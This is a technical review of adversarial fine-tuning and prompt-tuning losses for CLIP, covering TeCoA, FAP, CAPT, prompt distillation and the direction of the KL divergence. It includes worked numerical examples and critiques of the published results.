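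The text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) loss keeps the texts in the formula. With $\tilde{x}$ for the adversarial version of an image and $t_y$ for the text of its true class, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(\tilde{x}),g(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(\tilde{x}),g(t_j))/\tau\big)} .$$

This loss is the cross-entropy of CLIP's zero-shot classifier on the adversarial image. Lowering it moves the image's embedding closer to the text embedding of the correct class and away from those of the other classes, which is why the name includes "contrastive".

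*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Sibo Wang et al., 2024) computes it for a whole batch at once by multiplying a matrix of image embeddings by a matrix of text embeddings. The text encoder stays frozen.

TeCoA is the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, with this loss for both the attack and the training step and the text embeddings as a fixed final layer. Keeping that layer fixed makes a large difference. *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (2023), the page for Mao and colleagues' code, lists these accuracies for CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder:

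| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.56 | 6.57 |
| Standard adversarial training of the image encoder | 18.49 | 10.62 |
| TeCoA, learned image prompts | 53.00 | 32.00 |
| TeCoA, training of the image encoder | 55.97 | 38.18 |

Standard adversarial training lowered the encoder's clean accuracy by 46 points and raised its robust accuracy by four. Training the same encoder with TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by under nine points and raised robust accuracy by almost 32.

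Mao and colleagues trained with two PGD steps at $\epsilon=1/255$. Schlarmann and colleagues later got a considerably better model from the same loss in *Robust CLIP* (2024). According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), Schlarmann's group used ten PGD steps, two epochs of training instead of ten, and a different optimiser. Some of the weakness in early TeCoA results therefore came from the training settings.

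The texts also affect which adversarial images the model trains on, because the attack follows the gradient of the same image-text similarities. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) generates attacks using richer descriptions of each class instead of the hand-written template, and reports higher zero-shot robust accuracy across 16 datasets.

### From one term to two

The TeCoA loss uses only adversarial images, which Zhou and colleagues argued is a problem when labelled images are scarce. If CLIP already recognises the classes, a few learned vectors only need to make its predictions robust, but for classes it doesn't recognise, such as aircraft models, they must learn both the task and robustness from a handful of adversarial images.

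Their answer was to rebuild the loss on the pattern of TRADES. Let $P_v$ be the learned vectors on the image side and $P_t$ those on the text side, so that the embeddings become $f(x;P_v)$ and $g(t_i;P_t)$. With $p(x)$ for the class probabilities that CLIP computes from these embeddings, the two-term loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big).$$

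Zhou and colleagues call the trade-off weight $\lambda$ instead of $\beta$ and write the cosines directly inside CE and KL, leaving the temperature and the softmax implicit. The formula is otherwise the TRADES loss. The table compares it with the two losses it draws on, showing TeCoA in the image-prompt version that Zhou and colleagues started from.

| | TRADES | TeCoA with image prompts | FAP's two-term loss |
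|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | outputs of the final layer | cosines divided by τ | cosines divided by τ |
| Class weights | learned separately for each class | embeddings of hand-written texts | embeddings of texts with learned prompts |
| Training updates | the whole network | image prompts | image prompts and their projection to the text side |
| Clean images in the loss | yes | no | yes |
| Training attack raises | KL divergence | cross-entropy | KL divergence |

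### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and the candidate classes are "cat", "fox" and "car". The photograph's cosine similarities with the three texts are 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20. An attack changes them to 0.25, 0.26 and 0.20. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that CLIP's training allowed, gives softmax inputs of 28, 24 and 20 before the attack and 25, 26 and 20 after it.

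| Class | Cosine, clean | Probability, clean | Cosine, attacked | Probability, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (true) | 0.28 | 0.9817 | 0.25 | 0.2685 |
| fox | 0.24 | 0.0180 | 0.26 | 0.7297 |
| car | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.0018 |

The clean term is $-\ln 0.9817=0.018$, close to zero because CLIP is right and confident. The smoothness term is

$$0.9817\ln\frac{0.9817}{0.2685}+0.0180\ln\frac{0.0180}{0.7297}+0.0003\ln\frac{0.0003}{0.0018}\approx 1.273-0.067-0.001\approx 1.21\ \text{nats}.$$

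A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. With $\beta=1$, the total loss is 1.22, and nearly all of it comes from the smoothness term.

The attack moved the image very little relative to the texts. Its angle to "cat" grew by 1.8 degrees and its angle to "fox" shrank by 1.2 degrees. *TIMA* (2024), another method for adversarial training of CLIP, measures such shifts with a margin, which is the cosine for the most confusing wrong class minus the cosine for the true one. A positive margin means a wrong answer, and here the margin rises from −0.04 to 0.01. The odds between two classes are $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their cosines. They were therefore 55 to 1 in favour of "cat" before the attack and 2.7 to 1 in favour of "fox" after it.

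With a temperature of 1, the same cosines would give probabilities of 0.347, 0.333 and 0.320 before the attack and 0.338, 0.341 and 0.321 after it. The answer would still change from "cat" to "fox", but the KL divergence would be 0.0002 nats, less than a five-thousandth of its value at a temperature of 0.01. At $\tau = 0.01$, dividing by $\tau$ also makes the gradient on each cosine of the attacked image 100 times as large as the gradient on its score, which gives about −71 for "cat" and +71 for "fox". A training step therefore strongly raises the attacked image's similarity to "cat" and lowers its similarity to "fox".

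The TeCoA loss for the attacked image would be $-\ln 0.2685=1.32$, close to the two-term total of 1.22, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ almost equals the cross-entropy of the attacked image with its true label when the clean prediction is correct and almost certain. CLIP's temperature makes many predictions nearly certain, so the two losses train the model in similar ways on images it already gets right, but they differ on images it gets wrong. If the photograph showed a fox, the same cosines would give a TeCoA loss of only 0.32 but a clean term of 4.02, so the two-term loss would train the model much more strongly to classify the unaltered image correctly.

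The smoothness term also pushes the clean prediction to be less confident, since that would bring it closer to the attacked one. In the cat example, the clean term pushes the clean score for "cat" up with a gradient of 0.018, while the smoothness term pushes it down with a gradient of 0.089. With $\beta=1$, the two terms together make the clean prediction less certain, even though it was correct.

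### Text embeddings as movable class weights

The example held the texts fixed, as TeCoA does. In FAP, training also changes the text embeddings, so it can lower the smoothness term by changing what the image is compared with. Zhou and colleagues justified this by arguing that text embeddings learned from adversarial images would fit those images better. A hand-written text such as "a photo of a cat" describes what is in the picture but contains no information about adversarial perturbations.

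Other work also suggests that the original texts are poor anchors for robust training. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* attributes poor results with unmodified text embeddings to their high cosine similarity with one another, and spreads them apart before training. If two text embeddings point in nearly the same direction, an image can't be much closer to one than to the other. An attacker can also alter the text. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) therefore trains both encoders against attacks on images and texts together, while FAP's attacker changes only the image.

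FAP's class weights are more constrained than those of an ordinary classifier, which has a separate weight vector for each class and can change one during training without changing the rest. FAP passes a few shared vectors through the frozen text encoder together with each class name, so changing these vectors shifts the embeddings of all the classes at once. Because the class names remain in the input, the adapted model can classify images of new classes from their names alone.

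Movable texts also allow a bad solution in which the learned vectors make all three texts in the example nearly identical. Every image, attacked or not, would get a probability of about one third for each class. The smoothness term would be about zero and the clean term about $\ln 3=1.10$, so the total would be lower than the working classifier's 1.22 under attack. A larger $\beta$ increases this solution's advantage, but adding classes reduces it because the clean term becomes $\ln K$.

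Zhou and colleagues designed FAP partly to avoid such solutions. They started from MaPLe, an earlier method for clean images that learns vectors for the text encoder and linearly projects them to get the vectors for the image encoder. In some of their runs, this drove the smoothness term to zero early while the clean term stayed high. FAP instead computes the text vectors from the image vectors, $P_t=h(P_v)$, where $h$ is a learned linear projection. The text vectors can then change only through the image vectors and the projection, which they say stops the smoothness term from reaching zero. In the first version of their paper, they also argue that information should flow from the image side to the text side because the perturbations enter through the image encoder.

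### Pushing the image features apart

FAP adds one more factor to the loss. For each training image it computes the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial image embeddings, adds 1 so that the result is never negative, and multiplies the smoothness term by it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAP}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\,\Big[\cos\big(f(x;P_v),f(\tilde{x};P_v)\big)+1\Big]\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big).$$

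The bracketed factor ranges from 0, for opposite embeddings, to 2, for identical ones. If the two embeddings of the cat photograph had a cosine similarity of 0.9, the smoothness term would rise from 1.21 to 2.29. Training can lower this product by bringing the predictions together or by moving the image embeddings apart. The push to separate the embeddings is proportional to the KL divergence, so it is strongest on images where the attack changes the prediction and is zero where the predictions agree.

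This seems at odds with the usual aim of making a model insensitive to small perturbations. Zhou and colleagues justify it with a plot of image embeddings from one class of Caltech101. After training without the extra factor, some adversarial embeddings lay very close to clean ones. They interpreted this as the model taking a shortcut, lowering its loss by making the adversarial perturbations minimal, which produces weak examples that teach it little about robustness. With the factor, the clean and adversarial embeddings formed separate groups. The pixel budget is the same in both cases, so "minimal" must refer to how far the perturbation moves the embedding.

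Moving embeddings apart does not contradict the smoothness term in TRADES, which concerns predictions. CLIP scales its embeddings to unit length, so each cosine is a dot product. If an attack shifts the image embedding by a vector $d$, the cosine for class $i$ changes by $d\cdot g(t_i)$. A softmax ignores any change that is the same for all classes, so the prediction stays the same exactly when

$$d\cdot\big(g(t_i)-g(t_j)\big)=0\quad\text{for every pair of classes } i,j .$$

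Clean and adversarial embeddings can therefore differ widely in directions that do not distinguish the classes without changing the prediction. ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, and the differences between EuroSAT's ten class texts span at most nine. The differences between ImageNet's thousand class texts can span all 512, in which case equal predictions require equal embeddings.

The argument about a shortcut is less convincing. If even the strongest attack within the budget barely moves the embedding, the model is robust, and it stays robust for any texts that a user supplies later. Schlarmann and colleagues train CLIP's image encoder for this property. Closeness between clean and adversarial embeddings is a bad sign only if the training attack misses larger shifts that a stronger attack would find. This is quite possible with two PGD steps, but using more steps would address the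 problem more directly. Feature separation could also make new classes harder to tell apart, because a direction that does not distinguish the training classes may distinguish others.

Adding the factor helped only slightly in experiments. In the base-to-new test, Zhou and colleagues found that it raised average robust accuracy from 37.70% to 39.15% on the training classes and from 21.18% to 23.65% on new ones. The standard deviations of these accuracies across three runs of the full method were 2.15 and 2.57 points, so the gains could be chance. The way separation is measured has a large effect. When they used mean squared error instead of the cosine, robust accuracy on the training classes fell to 20.34%, while clean accuracy rose from 71.20% to 77.73%. Training the model to separate features can thus undo much of the robustness that the smoothness term provides.

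### How FAP trains

FAP starts from $k$ labelled images per class and a hand-written template for each task. For EuroSAT, the template is "a centered satellite photo of" followed by the class name. FAP inserts two learned vectors into the input of each of the first nine transformer blocks in both encoders. Training goes as follows for each batch of images.

1. Compute the text vectors from the image vectors with the projection $h$, and run both frozen encoders to get the clean probabilities $p(x)$.
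2. Take two PGD steps that raise $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x}))$, with both the step size and the budget at 1/255.
3. Compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAP}}$ from the clean and adversarial images.
4. Update the image vectors and the projection by one step of gradient descent, leaving CLIP's own weights unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues ran this loop for ten epochs, or five when adapting on ImageNet for the cross-dataset test. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and a learning rate that started at 0.0035 and decayed along a cosine curve after a warm-up epoch. The method trains about 0.42 million parameters. The 18 image vectors, with 768 numbers each, account for only 13,824 of these. A single projection from 768 to 512 numbers has 393,216. Adapting on 16 images of each ImageNet class took 0.71 days on one NVIDIA A40 graphics card.

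FAP's training attack raises the KL divergence, though the paper can be unclear about this. Its summary of the methods gives FAP's "attack-time loss" as TeCoA, which is cross-entropy, but this refers to the attack used for testing. The pseudocode uses the KL divergence for training and cross-entropy with the true label for testing. An appendix also says that the training attack uses the KL divergence, and its results for that choice are identical to the paper's main results. Zhou and colleagues add that training could use a cross-entropy attack too.

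For an image that CLIP classifies correctly and confidently, choosing between the KL divergence and cross-entropy makes little difference once the attack is under way. In the cat example, the gradient on the three scores of the attacked image is (−0.713, 0.712, 0.001) for the KL divergence and (−0.732, 0.730, 0.002) for cross-entropy. The two attacks differ on images that CLIP misclassifies, where the KL attack may push the prediction towards the right answer.

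The same appendix tests an attack that raises the whole product, including the factor for feature similarity. Robust accuracy on the training classes was 38.06%, compared with 38.05% for the simpler attack, so Zhou and colleagues kept the simpler one. They expected the product to yield perturbations that move the image features further. According to the formula, however, the product grows when the clean and adversarial features are more alike, so maximising it favours perturbations that keep them similar.

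Zhou and colleagues do not state where the training attack starts. Like TRADES, FAP must start slightly away from the clean image, because otherwise rounding errors would determine its first step. Sibo Wang and colleagues start their cross-entropy attack from a random point within the budget. The KL divergence is almost flat near the clean image, so even with a random start, the first step depends heavily on the noise. A two-step attack therefore has only one step with a reliable direction.

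## What should the adversarial prediction be compared with?

In TRADES and FAP, the smoothness term compares the model's prediction for an attacked image with its prediction for the clean image. The clean prediction may be wrong, and training can make it worse, so later methods add frozen CLIP or a second model as a reference. Methods also differ in how they compare two predictions, including which one comes first in the KL divergence.

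### Frozen CLIP as a reference

Training can lower the smoothness term by making the clean prediction less certain, as in the cat example. Frozen CLIP does not change during training, so its predictions cannot drift this way. It also recognises many classes that the few training images do not cover, and a model that stays close to it may keep more of that ability.

In 2024, Sibo Wang and colleagues introduced PMG-AFT, which applies this idea to fine-tuning CLIP's whole image encoder. It extends the TeCoA loss with distillation, which trains the fine-tuned model to reproduce the original CLIP's outputs.

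Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, brought frozen CLIP into few-shot prompt tuning. They argued that prompts learned from a few images overfit to the adversarial examples made from those images, so that accuracy on new images suffers with and without an attack. Their method, CAPT (Consistency-guided Adversarial Prompt Tuning), starts from a two-term loss, which is Equation 9 in their paper:

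$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde{x})\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

This is FAP's two-term loss with the KL divergence the other way round. CAPT then adds a second reference. With $p_0(x)$ for frozen CLIP's prediction on the clean image, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPT}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\Big[(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde{x})\,\|\,p(x)\big)+w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_0(x)\big)\Big].$$

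The first KL term ties the adversarial prediction to what the adapted model has learned about the task, and the second ties it to what CLIP had learned before adaptation. Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100 and recompute the weight $w$ during training.

They tested the parts of the loss on StanfordCars with 16 images per class.

| Terms in the loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
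| Cross-entropy on adversarial images only | 44.35 | 36.70 |
| Clean term only | 74.97 | 8.47 |
| Clean term + own clean prediction | 73.88 | 33.24 |
| Clean term + frozen CLIP's prediction | 75.69 | 29.44 |
| Clean term + both (CAPT) | 76.07 | 35.65 |

Comparing the adversarial prediction with the model's own clean prediction gave 3.8 points more robust accuracy than comparing it with frozen CLIP's, but 1.8 points less clean accuracy. Using both comparisons gave higher clean and robust accuracy than using either alone. It makes sense that the model's own prediction gave more robust accuracy on this dataset, because the adapted model soon recognises car models better than the original CLIP does. But the ablation covers only one dataset, and its figures for the full method match neither of the main results for that dataset (77.02% clean and 51.37% robust at $\epsilon=1/255$, 74.59% and 26.17%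 at 4/255), so it must have used some other setting.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues measured how well the benefit carries over to different images. They trained on 16 images per ImageNet class at $\epsilon=4/255$ and tested on ImageNet and three variants of it. The frozen CLIP term is meant to preserve general knowledge, but it helped most on the images closest to the training data. Adding it raised robust accuracy from 18.45% to 21.73% on ImageNet and from 14.08% to 17.04% on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs. Robust accuracy rose only from 15.24% to 15.67% on sketches of the same classes and from 12.36% to 13.38% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point on all four test sets.

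It is also unclear how good the frozen reference was. CAPT starts from an image encoder that TeCoA training has already made robust, and the method description does not specify whether the reference uses this encoder or the original one. With hand-written texts, the robust encoder for $\epsilon=4/255$ classifies only 10.33% of the StanfordCars test images correctly. The original CLIP with the same architecture classifies 60.40% correctly, so it would be a much better reference.

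### CAPT's adaptive weight

Yang and colleagues say that the weight $w$ should reflect how reliable each model's clean prediction is. Their formula is

$$w=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(p_0(x),y)\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(p_0(x),y)\big)+\exp\big(\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)\big)} .$$

The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so its exponential is one divided by that probability. Writing $p_y$ for the adapted model's probability of the true class and $p_{0,y}$ for frozen CLIP's, the formula simplifies to

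$$w=\frac{p_y}{p_y+p_{0,y}} .$$

This does the opposite of what the text describes. If the adapted model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and frozen CLIP gives it 0.2, the less reliable prediction gets a weight of $w=0.8$. A minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would give the intended weight of 0.2.

If the code follows the printed formula, frozen CLIP's share grows as the prompts fit the training images. Once $p_y$ is close to 1, that share is at least half, and it is largest on the images that frozen CLIP gets wrong. This could limit overfitting, but it would also pull attacked predictions towards wrong answers on subjects that CLIP classifies poorly, such as aircraft models. The ablation includes no run with a fixed weight, so it doesn't show whether adapting the weight helps.

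### A separate teacher

A model's own clean prediction has to serve as both a good classification and an easy target for the attacked prediction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, gave these jobs to two copies of CLIP, each with its own learned prompts in both encoders. The teacher receives only clean images and the student only adversarial ones. With $p_T$ and $p_S$ for their predictions, the losses are

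$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(p_T(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(\tilde{x})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_T(x)\big).$$

In each training step, PGD attacks the student by raising its cross-entropy with the true label. The student then updates its prompts to match the teacher, and the teacher updates its own prompts to fit the labels and, to a lesser degree, to move closer to the student. If the two shared their prompts, the sum of these losses would resemble the TRADES loss. The main difference from TRADES is that clean and adversarial images no longer compete for the same parameters.

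The student's loss uses no clean images or labels, so the student learns the classes through the teacher's predictions. Its accuracy on clean images still holds up, probably because a change of 1/255 barely alters an image.

Luo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2. The cat example suggests why a small value works. The smoothness term pushed the clean score for "cat" down about five times as hard as the clean term pushed it up, so a weight of 0.2 balances the two. In their experiments, robust accuracy peaked at 0.2. Above 0.4, the teacher's predictions became unreliable, which lowered the student's clean and robust accuracy.

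The comparison with FAP used 16 images per class, 50 training epochs and $\epsilon=1/255$ on the usual 11 datasets.

| Image encoder | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | FAP | 75.34 | 45.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | Adversarial Prompt Distillation | 75.73 | 48.38 |
| ViT-L/14 | FAP | 78.66 | 69.95 |
| ViT-L/14 | Adversarial Prompt Distillation | 81.58 | 73.53 |

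Much of the gain with the smaller encoder comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. Robust accuracy there rose from 33.6% to 47.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.8% to 76.9%. On the other ten datasets, the teacher added an average of 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 points of clean accuracy. The lead over FAP remained under AutoAttack, at 3.42 points.

Luo and colleagues also tried tuning the teacher on clean images and then freezing it. This version still beat FAP on both measures, but by less than the version in which the teacher keeps adjusting to the student. Tuning the teacher on the task therefore explains part of the gain, and feedback from the student adds more.

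### Another CLIP as a proxy

Distillation had already made ordinary image classifiers more robust, but usually with a robust teacher, because teachers without adversarial training had produced students that were easy to attack. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, avoid this requirement by using what they call "proxy adversarial robustness": an adversarial image made for one CLIP model often fails to fool a CLIP model with a different architecture. Even at $\epsilon=4/255$ and $8/255$, the other models they tried kept at least three quarters of their clean accuracy on images made to attack the ViT-B/32 version.

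A second, ordinary CLIP can therefore give a sensible prediction for the attacked image itself. Fu and colleagues use a ViT-B/16 model as the frozen proxy and train a ViT-B/32 model, the target, in two stages. With $p_P$ for the proxy's prediction, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{warm-up}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_P(x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_P(\tilde{x})\big).$$

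The warm-up stage compares the target's prediction on the attacked image with the proxy's prediction on the clean one. It uses a learning rate of 0.00005 to protect the target's general knowledge, and keeps a running average of the weights. The transfer stage shows the same attacked image to both models and raises the learning rate to 0.05. At the start of each epoch, it averages the current weights with those from the warm-up to keep the target from moving too far from the warm-up weights.

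Fu and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and tested on 16 datasets with PGD-10 at $\epsilon=1/255$. PMG-AFT averaged 55.18% clean and 29.95% robust accuracy. The transfer loss alone gave 52.31% and 38.06%, and both stages gave 57.75% and 35.16%. Compared with PMG-AFT, using the proxy's attacked prediction as the target improved robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy, which adding the warm-up recovered.

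The student still has to train on attacked images. Distilling from the same proxy using only clean images gave a robust accuracy of 11.72%. An adversarially fine-tuned proxy led to lower robust accuracy than the original proxy on nine of the ten datasets in that comparison.

The full method's robust accuracy fell by about two thirds, from 35.16% under PGD-10 to 11.43% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT's fell to 5.58%, so the proxy still helped under the stronger attack.

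The theoretical support for the method is weak. Fu and colleagues bound the target's error by its distance from the proxy plus the proxy's error, which requires a measure that obeys the triangle inequality. They wrongly state that KL divergence does. For example, if three two-class predictions give the first class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the KL divergence from the first prediction to the last is 1.76 nats, but the two steps through the middle one add up to only 0.88.

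### Which prediction comes first in the KL divergence?

Papers that cite TRADES differ in how they order the two predictions in its smoothness term. FAP puts the clean prediction first, CAPT puts the adversarial one first, and Adversarial Prompt Distillation uses one order for the teacher and the other for the student. The printed order may not match what the code computes, because these papers separate the two predictions with a comma, and in PyTorch, a common neural network library, calling the KL function with arguments $(a,b)$ computes $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,a)$.

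The order changes the loss considerably. In the cat example, the cosines with "cat", "fox" and "car" were 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 before the attack and 0.25, 0.26 and 0.20 after it. At a temperature of 0.01, the two directions compare as follows.

| | KL(clean‖adversarial) | KL(adversarial‖clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "cat" (nats) | 1.27 | −0.35 |
| Contribution of "fox" (nats) | −0.07 | 2.70 |
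| Contribution of "car" (nats) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total (nats) | 1.21 | 2.36 |
| Gradient on the attacked image's "cat" score | −0.71 | −0.98 |
| Gradient on the clean image's "cat" score | 0.09 | 0.71 |

KL divergence weights each class by its probability in the first prediction. KL(clean‖adversarial) therefore depends mainly on "cat", which is likely in the clean prediction but not in the adversarial one, whereas KL(adversarial‖clean) depends mainly on "fox", which the attack has made likely but which is very unlikely in the clean prediction.

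Gradient descent lowers a score whose gradient is positive, so both directions of the KL divergence make the clean prediction less sure of "cat". This push is eight times as strong with KL(adversarial‖clean), and the clean term opposes it with a gradient of only 0.018. The choice of direction is therefore connected to the choice of reference. KL(adversarial‖clean) cannot damage frozen CLIP or a frozen proxy, because they receive no gradient, but it can damage the model's own clean prediction unless the code blocks that part of the gradient.

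The two KL directions differ even more when an attack succeeds completely. Suppose it moves the cosines to 0.20, 0.28 and 0.20, making the model almost certain of "fox". The gradient on the attacked "cat" score is then −0.98 for KL(clean‖adversarial) but only −0.004 for KL(adversarial‖clean). The second is so small because each class's gradient has its attacked probability as a factor, and the probability of "cat" is now close to zero. Training with KL(adversarial‖clean) would therefore hardly correct the worst mistakes. This matters most for ordinary CLIP at the start of adaptation, when nearly every attack succeeds. CAPT avoids much of the problem by starting from an encoder that is already robust.

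Two studies argue for putting the adversarial prediction first. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, compare the attacked prediction with frozen CLIP's clean prediction and give more weight to images on which the attack does more damage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-p_{y_i}(\tilde{x}_i)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde{x}_i)\,\|\,p_0(x_i)\big).$$

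Here $p_{y_i}(\tilde{x}_i)$ is the probability of the true class under attack. The weight would be 0.73 for the cat photograph and 0.05 for an image whose true class kept a probability of 0.95. They prefer this direction because it heavily penalises a high probability for a class that is unlikely under the clean prediction, while the other direction mostly matches the classes that are likely under it. This reasoning agrees with the contributions in the table above, but not with the gradients when the attack succeeds completely.

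The full loss also contains the TeCoA loss and a penalty on the distance between the fine-tuned and frozen encoders' embeddings of the attacked image. After training on TinyImageNet, the TeCoA loss alone averaged 45.58% clean and 30.39% robust accuracy over 15 datasets. Adding the weighted KL term raised these to 51.50% and 33.64%, and then adding the embedding penalty raised them to 53.65% and 34.92%. Naghavian and Tavassolipour say their experiments favour KL(adversarial‖clean), but they don't compare the two directions in any of their tables. The gain from the KL term could instead come from the weighting or from the frozen reference.

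Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. They are concerned that attacks can make CLIP more confident as well as wrong, and that the softmax discards some of the information about confidence. For example, if an attack lowered all the cosine similarities by 0.05, CLIP's class probabilities would not change, even though the image would match every text less well.

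To keep this information, they convert the cosines into the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities:

$$\alpha_k=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\cos(f(x),g(t_k))+1}{\tau'}\Big),\qquad \tau'=0.07 .$$

The ratios between the Dirichlet parameters serve as class probabilities, and the sum of the parameters measures how much evidence the image provides. Lowering every cosine by 0.05 cuts each parameter by about half. The loss adds the KL divergence between the adversarial and clean Dirichlet distributions to the TeCoA loss. Lu and colleagues put the adversarial distribution first in the KL divergence because that direction allows the model to have little evidence for irrelevant classes, whereas the reverse direction flattens the evidence across classes.

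They trained on TinyImageNet and averaged the results over 16 datasets at $\epsilon=1/255$.

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA alone | 43.83 | 29.86 | 28.74 |
| + KL(clean‖adversarial), class probabilities | 45.03 | 30.12 | 29.13 |
| + KL(adversarial‖clean), class probabilities | 45.05 | 29.98 | 28.80 |
| + KL(clean‖adversarial), Dirichlet | 36.72 | 25.01 | 24.36 |
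| + KL(adversarial‖clean), Dirichlet | 54.17 | 32.20 | 30.58 |

With class probabilities, the direction of the KL divergence made almost no difference, though KL(clean‖adversarial) did very slightly better under attack. With Dirichlet distributions, KL(adversarial‖clean) raised clean accuracy by 17 points and accuracy under PGD by about 7. These results therefore support KL(adversarial‖clean) only for the Dirichlet version, and not for FAP and CAPT, which both use class probabilities.

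The Dirichlet loss also did badly where CLIP's clean predictions were poor. On EuroSAT, the model trained with it reached 19.29% accuracy on clean images and 2.99% under PGD, compared with 11.88% under PGD for TeCoA. Lu and colleagues explain that CLIP's predictions for such images contain little reliable structure for the loss to preserve.

Both studies bear only indirectly on few-shot training. They fine-tune the whole image encoder on a large dataset for zero-shot use on other datasets, and their loss includes cross-entropy on adversarial images, which gives a strong gradient even when KL(adversarial‖clean) gives almost none. In FAP and CAPT, adversarial images affect training only through the KL terms, so the direction of the KL divergence could matter more there. A few-shot experiment comparing the two directions on class probabilities would be more convincing than these arguments.

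The size of either study's lead over PMG-AFT is also uncertain, because PMG-AFT's own results differ widely between papers. Its average accuracy under AutoAttack is 31.55% in Naghavian and Tavassolipour's comparison, 17.88% in Lu and colleagues' and 5.58% in Fu and colleagues', even though all three use a ViT-B/32 model fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, attacked at $\epsilon=1/255$ and tested on largely overlapping datasets.

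The term "reverse KL divergence" does not refer to the same direction in every paper. Lu and colleagues use it for KL(adversarial‖clean), whereas Naghavian and Tavassolipour use it for KL(clean‖adversarial).

### Other measures of difference

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the question of direction. It compares each prediction with the average of the two and takes the mean of the resulting KL divergences:

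$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

It cannot exceed $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats), however far apart the predictions are. For the cat photograph it is 0.33 nats, about a quarter of KL(clean‖adversarial).

Zhou and colleagues tried both measures in FAP's two-term loss. They also tried three ways to measure the separation between clean and adversarial image embeddings, a quantity FAP adds to the smoothness term. The table gives averages over 11 datasets in the base-to-new test.

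| Measure of difference | Separation term | Base, clean (%) | Base, robust (%) | New, clean (%) | New, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JS | none | 74.02 | 34.38 | 56.91 | 20.75 |
| KL | none | 71.20 | 37.70 | 49.52 | 21.18 |
| KL | mean squared error | 77.73 | 20.34 | 64.73 | 15.90 |
| KL | mean absolute error | 74.02 | 30.56 | 57.41 | 17.59 |
| KL | cosine (FAP) | 70.60 | 39.15 | 51.79 | 23.65 |

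On the training classes, JS had 2.8 points higher clean accuracy than KL but 3.3 points lower robust accuracy. On new classes, JS was 7.4 points higher on clean images and only 0.4 points lower under attack, so it looks like the better choice for someone who expects new classes and mostly unaltered images.

Part of this difference may come from the size of the penalty rather than its shape. With the same trade-off weight, a smaller JS value gives the clean term more influence, much as a lower weight would. Lowering the weight in the full FAP loss from 1.5 to 1 had a similar effect on the training classes, where clean accuracy rose from 70.60% to 71.95% and robust accuracy fell from 39.15% to 36.31%. A fair comparison would tune the weight separately for each measure.

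The same caution applies to the separation terms. For embeddings of unit length, the squared distance is $2-2\cos$, so squared error and cosine similarity contain the same information on very different scales. At a cosine of 0.9, FAP's factor is 1.9, while the squared error averaged over 512 dimensions is about 0.0004. Squared error gave high clean and low robust accuracy, as one would expect if the smoothness term had lost most of its influence. Of the three, only cosine improved robust accuracy over KL alone, but the experiment does not show that it is the better measure when each is suitably scaled.

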